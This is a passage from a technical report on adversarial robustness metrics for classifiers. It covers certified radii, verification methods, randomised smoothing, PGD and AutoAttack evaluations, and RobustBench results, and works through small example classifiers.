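Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a positive number, like the factor of 5 in A's score, does not change the decision boundary or any ρ(x), so it should not change a robustness metric either. The test below is this report's own calculation. It treats A and B as logistic models, in which the probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s.

At u = 0.2, A's score is 1 and its gradient has norm 5. For a logistic model, the Fisher norm is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient norm, which gives 0.197 × 25 = 4.9. Multiplying the score by 10 raises it to 10 and the gradient norm to 50, but p(1 − p) shrinks to 0.000045, so the Fisher norm falls to about 0.11. By this measure, A is now 43 times as robust at this point, although the distance to the nearest error has not changed. Multiplying the original score by 2 instead raises the Fisher norm to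 10.5, making A less robust by the same measure.

The next table gives the results over the five test points, except for the margin ratio, which is for (0.2, 0.3).

| Metric | Better if | A | A × 10 | B | B × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm | lower | 5 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Margin over Lipschitz constant | higher | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average Fisher norm | lower | 2.94 | 3.35 | 0.24 | 4.52 |
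| Average reciprocal Fisher norm | higher | 1.5 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 | 0.22 |
| RDI | higher | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| SPADE | lower | 1 | 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 |

Scaling up a model's scores increases the raw gradient norm. It does not change the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, because both grow by the same factor. CLEVER estimates this ratio, so scaling does not affect it either.

Both Fisher scores rank B as more robust than A with the original scores, but A as more robust than B when both sets of scores are multiplied by 10. The enormous reciprocal for A comes from the single point (−1.0, −0.3), where the model has become almost certain. Zhang and colleagues interpret high confidence as a sign of a stable region, but here it is only a result of the scale. This is the same saturation as in Goodfellow's example of sigmoid units. The probabilities are nearly flat at x and then change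 abruptly on the way to the boundary, so a measurement taken only at x misses the change.

Another problem with metrics based on neuron outputs is that they can change even when the network's scores do not. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's scores the same for every input, but the neuron's output then changes ten times as much under any perturbation. This affects both definitions of neuron sensitivity, and NCCR if the neuron is among those chosen.

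RDI and SPADE pass the rescaling test, but neither gives a result in the units of the input. An evaluator with a perturbation budget of 0.25 can compare that budget directly with a margin ratio of 0.2 or 0.3, but cannot tell from an RDI of 0.41 or a SPADE score of 1 whether a change of 0.25 is enough to cause an error.

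## Certificates that prove a minimum level of robustness

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error, as long as the model classifies the input correctly, the proof is valid and the program that computes the radius has no bugs. A CLEVER score is an estimate of this distance and can exceed it. However, a certified radius may be far smaller than the true distance and may take hours to compute, and some certification methods work only for specially built networks.

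*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) points out that a certificate guarantees a stable label, not a correct one. Classifier A mislabels the point (−0.1, 0.3), and a certificate of 0.09 there would guarantee only that A gives the same wrong label to every point within 0.09. Robustness also differs from certifiability. A network may resist every known attack and still be too complicated for any practical proof. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but that certificate guarantees little robustness if the test points lie close to the boundary.

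### Complete verification

A verifier takes a model, an input and a budget, and tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Given enough time, a complete verifier always settles the question, either with a proof or with a perturbed input that gets a different label. An incomplete verifier is faster, but its failure to find a proof leaves the question open. (ISO/IEC 24029-2, which a later section covers, concerns formal methods of this kind.)

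Complete verification works for ReLU networks because they consist of linear pieces. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Fixing the state of every unit makes the scores linear in the input, so finding the lowest margin within an L∞ budget is an ordinary linear program. Verification is still hard because the number of combinations of states can reach 2ⁿ for n units, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

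Solvers are designed to avoid checking every combination of unit states. Reluplex, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, searches for an input that satisfies the network's equations and gets a different label, splitting the problem on a unit's state only when necessary. Mixed-integer methods represent the state of each uncertain unit with a variable that must be 0 or 1, then use general optimisation software for the search.

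Newer verifiers combine this splitting with the faster bounds described below, but they still struggle with networks that were not trained to be verifiable. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* applied one of them, α,β-CROWN, to adversarially trained networks with only seven layers. On every benchmark, the verifier failed to verify any of the first ten images within the 1,000-second limit.

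### Bound propagation through two ReLU units

Incomplete verifiers compute bounds on each layer's outputs from bounds on its inputs. To illustrate this, we can rewrite classifier B, whose score is v, as a small ReLU network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(u + v + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(u + 2), and the score h₁ − h₂. Both units are active around all five test points, so the score there is still (u + v + 2) − (u + 2) = v.

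The simplest method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. At the point (0.2, 0.3), with an L∞ budget of 0.25, it goes as follows:

1. The input u lies between −0.05 and 0.45, and v lies between 0.05 and 0.55.
2. So h₁ lies between 2.00 and 3.00, and h₂ between 1.95 and 2.45.
3. So the score lies between 2.00 − 2.45 = −0.45 and 3.00 − 1.95 = 1.05.

The lower limit is negative, so IBP cannot certify the point at this budget, although the real score never falls below 0.05. The limit is loose because IBP treats the two units as independent. To reach it, u would have to be −0.05 in one unit and 0.45 in the other at the same time. For a general budget ε the lower limit is 0.3 − 3ε, so IBP can certify this point only for budgets below 0.1, a third of the true distance.

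Linear bound propagation, used in the CROWN family of verifiers, represents each unit's output as a formula in the inputs. In this example, u cancels, leaving a lower limit of 0.05, which is enough for a valid proof. A complete verifier gives the same answer because both units stay on for every input within the budget, so only one of the four on-off combinations can occur.

Linear bounds become loose when a unit could be either on or off. If its input lies between −1 and 1, the upper bound is the straight line that rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1. That line allows an output of 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. These errors add up across the layers of a deep network.

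Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss so that the finished network is easy to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that training with tighter linear bounds has consistently given worse results than training with the cruder interval bound propagation (IBP), and cites earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth training objective. The best recent methods for ReLU networks combine IBP with adversarial training. The combined objective is no longer a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier produces them after training.

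### Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is a certificate if the constant is a proven upper bound. Brau and colleagues state the result for a network with one score per label. If the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm, the certified radius is

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the full list of scores. Classifier A, written with the two scores 2.5u and −2.5u, has L = 3.54. At (0.2, 0.3) its margin is 1.0, so the radius is 1.0/(1.414 × 3.54) = 0.2, which equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

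The bound for an ordinary deep network is the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no input reaches the worst case in all ten. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can lengthen a change, usually with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and a certificate can be calculated using only the scores the network already computes.

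Some methods add a penalty that makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Others compute the weights from a formula whose result is always orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The network must have a limited Lipschitz constant and also learn large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one colour image from CIFAR-10. A standard network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. The approach also does not apply to standard transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

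These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Early stopping can also cause errors. The power method, a common way to compute a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. CLEVER can make the same kind of error, but it only claims to estimate the radius, not to prove it. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray exploited flaws in one certifier's published code. The code certified a model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, although the model had adversarial examples well within that radius. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

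### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose internals are unknown. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The resulting "smoothed" classifier changes its vote gradually as the input moves, however jagged the original was. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its certified L2 radius in 2019:

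r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels under the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.99, then p₂ is at most 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

For a straight boundary, the formula is exact. With σ = 0.5, noise leaves the point (0.2, 0.3) on the correct side of A's boundary with probability 0.655, which corresponds to 0.4 standard deviations, so the radius is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Brau and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹ of each label's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, which is why smoothing resembles the previous method. The known constant comes from averaging over noise instead of from how the model is built.

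The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover the original model deployed without the noise and voting. It also holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because the evaluator has to estimate p₁ from a sample and use a cautious lower limit.

The sample size limits the certified radius even when all the votes agree. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.75 from 100 samples, 1.23 from 1,000 and 1.91 from 100,000. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

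*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images were classified correctly and certified at a radius of 0.75, and 32.7% of ImageNet images at 1.5. Some of its results cannot come from the formula above alone. For example, the 8.52% it reports at a radius of 2.0 with noise of 0.25 would need a top-label probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, which no feasible sample could establish, so the method presumably uses a further bound. On ImageNet, the strongest competitors seem to be methods that use diffusion models (image generators that can also remove noise). Only these methods beat the one proposed in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), though it was 9 to 12 times as fast.

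### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate covering the whole budget. In the four-family scheme, the radius belongs with the model-based metrics, but certified accuracy also counts correct labels, so it shares something with the test-data-based family. Every input that it counts is robust, and an attack can never succeed on a robust input, so

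certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

With smoothing, the first inequality holds only at the stated confidence, and all three quantities must refer to the smoothed model.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the model. At an L∞ radius of 0.25, classifier A has a robust accuracy of 60% and classifier B has 100%. Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies 60% for A because its bounds are exact for A's single linear score. It certifies 0% for B in its two-unit form, so it ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order. Linear bound propagation certifies 100% for B.

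The same thing happens with real networks. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) tested a network for handwritten digits with a slow verifier, which certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining inputs, raised the figure to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. In theory the slow verifier should have certified everything the faster one did, but it often failed to converge. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, so the true value lay between 36% and 48%. Reporting only the 22% would have made the network look less than half as robust as it might be. Maleki and colleagues also warn that a network trained with one kind of bound often does poorly under a verifier that uses another.

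### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the same L∞ budgets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* proposes the AD-CERT training method, and SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The last column gives the highest adversarial accuracy found at each budget. The CIFAR-10 value at 8/255 comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which uses the public RobustBench leaderboard. The other values in that column come from the seven-layer networks in the AD-CERT experiments, so larger networks may well do better.

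| Data set and budget | Certified model | Certified accuracy | Same model, attacked | Best attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 93.98% | 94.64% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.08% | 68.39% | 73.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 35.84% | 36.69% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 40.39% | not reported | 75.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 28.19% | 31.14% | 33.16% |

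SortNet, a Lipschitz-based method, leads at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders in that setting.

Most of the gap of 35 to 40 points at 8/255 comes from differences between the networks rather than from weak proofs. For the AD-CERT network, the certified and attacked figures differ by less than one point, so its robust accuracy is known almost exactly. An adversarially trained network with the same seven layers scored 41.99% under attack, about five points more than the AD-CERT network, and its clean accuracy was 73.55% against 53.69%. The leaderboard's best model is far larger, and it is not known how much of its 75.28% accuracy under attack would remain under a better attack. The smaller adversarially trained network had a certified accuracy of about zero, and there is no reason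 to expect a verifier to do better on a much bigger one.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also rank models differently. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using the same verifier for both networks, CC-DIST had higher accuracy under attack than AD-CERT (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Because these ranges overlap, it is impossible to tell from these results which network is more robust.

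Most Lipschitz-based work uses the L2 norm. The largest CIFAR-10 model of Hu and colleagues, trained with extra generated images, has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a budget of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Bunzel gives an average adversarial accuracy of 76.36% for 20 defended models at the larger budget of 0.5. Those models should be at least as accurate at 0.42, so the gap between certified and adversarial accuracy in L2 is also more than 20 points, even against the average defended model.

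On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two L2 budgets. The network for 36/255 had a certified accuracy of 41.2% and a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the network for a budget of 1 had 22.4% and 41.0%. RobustBench tests its ImageNet models only in L∞, so its results can't be used to estimate the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at these budgets.

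### Certificates for text

With text, researchers can sometimes check every perturbation and so find out how loose the proofs are. In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measure a change by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. They bound how much each edit can change a classifier's margin, divide the margin by that bound and round down to a whole number of edits.

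One of their models sorted news stories from the AG-News data set by topic, with a clean accuracy of 74.80%. They ran the model on every text that a single edit could produce, up to about 86,000 per story, and found a robust accuracy of 62.07%. The attack gave a close estimate of 62.20%. The certificates covered only 38.80%, so nearly all of the gap between the attack and certificate figures came from the proof failing to certify texts that were robust. An IBP-based method certified 29.10% and took 32 seconds per text, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the Lipschitz method.

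An exhaustive check took too long for two edits. Certified accuracy fell to 13.93%, while the model still classified 46.47% of the stories correctly under the attack. The method has so far covered only small convolutional networks that take individual characters as input. On a set of film reviews, the constraint reduced clean accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6%.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

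All these figures assume that a perturbation within the budget leaves the true label unchanged. Suppose the true label in the two-classifier example changes at v = 0.1 instead of v = 0. The five test points keep their labels, and B still has a certified accuracy of 100% at a budget of 0.25. But the certificate at (0.2, 0.3) also covers (0.2, 0.06), where the true label is now −1, so it guarantees that B misclassifies that point.

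Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They took a model with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at an L∞ budget of 0.4, where pixels range from 0 to 1, and searched within that budget for changes that would turn one digit into another. Forty people then labelled the altered images. On 100 images made by an algorithm, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time.

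One reply is that the proof is correct but the budget was too large. Tramèr and colleagues call for more careful choice of budgets, and the usual budgets for colour pictures are smaller than those known to change what people see. They cite work in which changes of 25/255 fooled people on CIFAR-10, about three times the standard 8/255. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, but RobustBench uses 4/255. These examples suggest that the standard budgets are reasonable, though they do not rule out label changes within those budgets.

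Smaller budgets only partly solve the problem. In the digit experiments, even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered images than an undefended model did. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always matches the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task, since a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would make no mistakes. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training brought their models closer to human judgement, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

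The objection applies to the MNIST row in the table. In 26% of attempts, a person editing digits by hand within the budget of 0.3 changed the label that people gave them. If that rate is typical, a model with 94% certified accuracy at this budget must mislabel some altered version of at least a fifth of the test images.

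## Accuracy on adversarially perturbed test data

Bunzel notes that papers on defences usually report both accuracy on clean test data and accuracy under an attack. The latter, called adversarial accuracy, is the simplest of the test-data-based metrics. It requires no proof and works on networks of any size, but it is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

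### How the budget and the count change the result

For classifiers A and B, the distances to the decision boundary are known, so comparing them with each perturbation budget gives the accuracy under the best possible attack in either the L2 or the L∞ norm.

| Budget | Adversarial accuracy of A | Adversarial accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 80% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 60% | 0% |

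Which classifier scores higher depends on the budget. All of B's points lie exactly 0.3 from its boundary, so B's accuracy drops from 100% to 0% between the last two rows, while A's stays the same. The results also depend on the norm, since both classifiers score 0% at an L0 budget of 1.

Real networks usually decline more gradually, but the budget still has a large effect. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network called JEM-10 that scored 47.97% at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. (A later section covers metrics that combine many budgets.)

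Some papers report the attack success rate instead, and its value depends on how they treat inputs that the model already gets wrong. At a budget of 0.25, an attack on A turns one of the four correctly classified points into an error, which is a success rate of 25%. Counting the point that A misclassifies without any attack gives two errors out of five, or 40%. With the narrower definition,

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

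which for A is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The narrower rate can flatter a model with poor clean accuracy. A model with 50% clean accuracy and a 10% success rate classifies 45% of inputs correctly under attack. One with 90% clean accuracy and a 40% success rate classifies 54% correctly, although its success rate is four times as high.

A metric's name does not reliably indicate which quantity a paper reports. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) defines "adversarial accuracy on white-box attacks" as the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, so a high value is bad, but defines "adversarial accuracy on black-box attacks" as the share that the model gets right.

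Measured accuracy also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks tend to use targeted ones and papers proposing defences tend to use untargeted ones, because each choice makes the paper's claim more convincing. There is a case for using targeted attacks on ImageNet, because many of its labels are similar and an error such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter much.

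### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for errors within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. In the L∞ norm, the attack works as follows:

1. Start at the test input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss.
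3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If any pixel has now changed by more than ε, reduce its change to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check the model's label.

Suppose the attack starts at A's point (0.2, 0.3), with a budget of 0.25 and a step of 0.1. Only u affects A's loss, so v stays at 0.3. The first two steps reduce u to 0.1 and then 0. The third would reduce it to −0.1, but that exceeds the budget, so the attack sets u to −0.05 instead. A wrongly labels the final point −1. Evaluators often run the attack from several random starting points and count an error if any run succeeds.

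Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD central to both testing and training. Their training method looks for the network weights θ that minimise

E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where L is the loss, y is the true label and δ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. PGD approximates the maximum for each training image, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

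They tested one of the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD run on an ordinarily trained copy of the network | 86.0% |
| PGD run on a separate copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| One gradient step on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD on the network itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD on the network itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

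The same network's adversarial accuracy at the same perturbation budget ranges from 45.8% to 86.0%, depending on the attack. The lowest value is the most informative because it is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD was close to the best possible attack of its kind. For a handful of images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse errors. The conjecture has held up well for their own kind of network. The version on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and, after years of better attacks, still has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

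PGD can fail badly on other networks. Croce and Hein identify two causes, the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model gives its answer a probability near 1, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, which is another case of gradient masking. Multiplying A's scores by 100 is enough to cause this. If PGD starts at the test points, the zero gradient leaves every point where it was, and A's measured accuracy would be 80% at any budget.

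Croce and Hein found the same problem in a real CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved PGD attack using cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy only to 79.67%, but a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

### Defences that failed under better attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often such errors had misled researchers. It examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each original paper had set for the attacker.

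| Defence | Data set | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (moves inputs towards more typical images) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
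| Compression, cropping and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding lowered that accuracy, probably because the combined model was trained against a weak attack and did not learn to resist a strong one.

The original evaluations sometimes contained warning signs. An attacker who knows a model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, yet adversarial examples made on another network reduced the accuracy of the 80% model to 67%. Athalye and colleagues also list one-step attacks that outperform multi-step ones, random sampling that finds errors when a gradient attack finds none, and a success rate that barely rises with the budget. An attack with no budget limit should always succeed, so a failure means the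 attack is flawed.

They also recommend running several attacks and keeping the strongest result for each image, rather than the results of the attack that is strongest on average. B shows the difference at a budget of 0.35. An attack that only moves points down causes errors on the three positive points, leaving an accuracy of 40%. One that only moves points up causes errors on the two negative points, leaving 60%. Reporting only the stronger attack gives 40%, but the correct value is 0% because every point is misclassified under one of the two attacks.

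### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs after a defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended or ordinary baseline model.

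The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used well-known tools. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an "adaptive" attack that had worked against an earlier defence. Another was to maximise a loss that did not correspond to errors, so even a perfect search could fail to find an error. No single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

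Croce and Hein nevertheless built an automatic test, AutoAttack, which they present as a minimum standard. It needs no tuning and combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- a similar version with a loss that does not change when all scores are multiplied by the same number;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error;
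- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

An input counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining them matters because each one sometimes fails. On at least one model, the version using cross-entropy loss left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. For the version using the scale-independent loss, the largest gap on any model was under 12 points.

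In tests of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack also changed the ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, it lowered the highest reported accuracy from 68.7% to 36.45%. The much older network by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

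AutoAttack's estimate of accuracy under attack can be close to the true value or far too high. For one network for handwritten digits, it left an accuracy of 93.96%, while a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately makes gradients useless. Its paper reported an accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and running more random searches lowered this to 7.40%. An adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues left only 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

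### The leading results in 2026

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, so that new defences do not simply adapt to AutoAttack. The leaderboard therefore has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that anyone has found, and it ranks models by the second. The top two entries for each CIFAR data set, at an L∞ budget of 8/255, are:

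| Data set | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

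MeanSparse is a component added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. It seems to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points on both data sets. But a further attack, which approximates the gradient through the added component, lowers both networks' accuracy to slightly below that of the originals. These results are therefore not good evidence that MeanSparse adds any robustness.

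Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model. The previous section compared certified accuracy with the same 75.28% figure. Using 73.71% instead narrows that gap by about 1.6 percentage points. Bunzel's leading figures for ImageNet (62.12% at an L∞ budget of 4/255) and for CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm (87.28% at 0.5) also come from MeanSparse networks under AutoAttack, so they may be too high as well.

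The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the WideResNet-94-16 as first on CIFAR-10. Progress may have slowed, or fewer researchers may be submitting models. The paper also shows that close rankings are sensitive to the evaluation procedure. Using a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks, it reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, while first and second place on CIFAR-10 are only 0.61 points apart.

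### The cost in clean accuracy

Training a network to resist attacks usually makes it somewhat less accurate on clean data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras and colleagues, reports that clean accuracy falls as the attacker used in training gets stronger. It argues that this may be an unavoidable result of the two goals differing, not just a flaw in the training method.

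Suppose a classifier can predict a point's label from the sign of either of two coordinates, u and v. The sign of v is always right, but a change of 0.3 is enough to reverse it. The sign of u is wrong for one point in five, but it is usually harder to reverse because u tends to be farther from zero. A classifier trained only for accuracy on unperturbed data would do best with v, while one that must withstand changes of 0.35 does better with u.

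Still, a trade-off between two models does not prove that every classifier must make it. A third classifier, with the score u + 2v + 0.2, beats both A and B, with a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 80% at an L2 budget of 0.35. No classifier can reach 100% robust accuracy at this budget. The points (−0.1, 0.3) and (−0.4, −0.3) have opposite labels and are 0.67 apart, so some inputs lie within 0.35 of both, and a classifier would have to give those inputs both labels to be robust at both points.

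Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two kinds of failure:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. At a budget of 0.25, A has 20% of each. At 0.35, B has no natural error and 100% boundary error. The TRADES training method balances the two. On RobustBench, a TRADES network is about two points less accurate on clean inputs than the network by Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture (84.92% versus 87.14%), but about nine points more accurate under attack (53.08% versus 44.04%).

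How much adversarial training appears to reduce clean accuracy depends on which ordinary models are used for comparison. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 in the L∞ norm, the robust models averaged 12.0 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary model of any kind. For the 41 robust models with a published figure for an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, the average gap was 7.9 points. It was 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 in L2, 8.5 for ImageNet and 14.0 for CIFAR-100.

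These averages include many older models, and the gap can be much smaller. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an adversarial accuracy of 0%. A robust network with the same architecture reaches 93.69% and 63.89%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the robust network was trained with 10 million synthetic images, which might also have improved the ordinary network. But it suggests that a good part of the usual loss of clean accuracy comes from a shortage of training data.

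### SCORE and the definition of robust error

In their 2022 paper *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes partly from how researchers define robust error. The usual definition compares the model's prediction for the perturbed input x + δ with the true label of the original input x. Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, compares it with the true label of x + δ.

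Let p be the true probabilities of the labels, q the model's probabilities, and D a measure of the difference between them. The two definitions are

usual robust error = E[max over δ of D(p(x), q(x + δ))],

SCORE = E[max over δ of D(p(x + δ), q(x + δ))].

A model that always gives the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero at any perturbation budget. Under the usual definition, the same model has a positive error wherever the true probabilities change within the budget, so training on that definition pushes the model's predictions to be smoother than the true probabilities.

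The change can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose the true label in the two-classifier example is +1 when v is above zero and −1 when it is below. B then makes no errors under the new definition, apart from ties on the boundary. A fails at all five points for a budget of 0.35. For example, moving (0.6, 0.3) to (0.6, −0.05) changes the true label to −1, but A still predicts +1. At this budget, the usual definition gives 60% for A and 0% for B, while the new one gives 0% and 100%.

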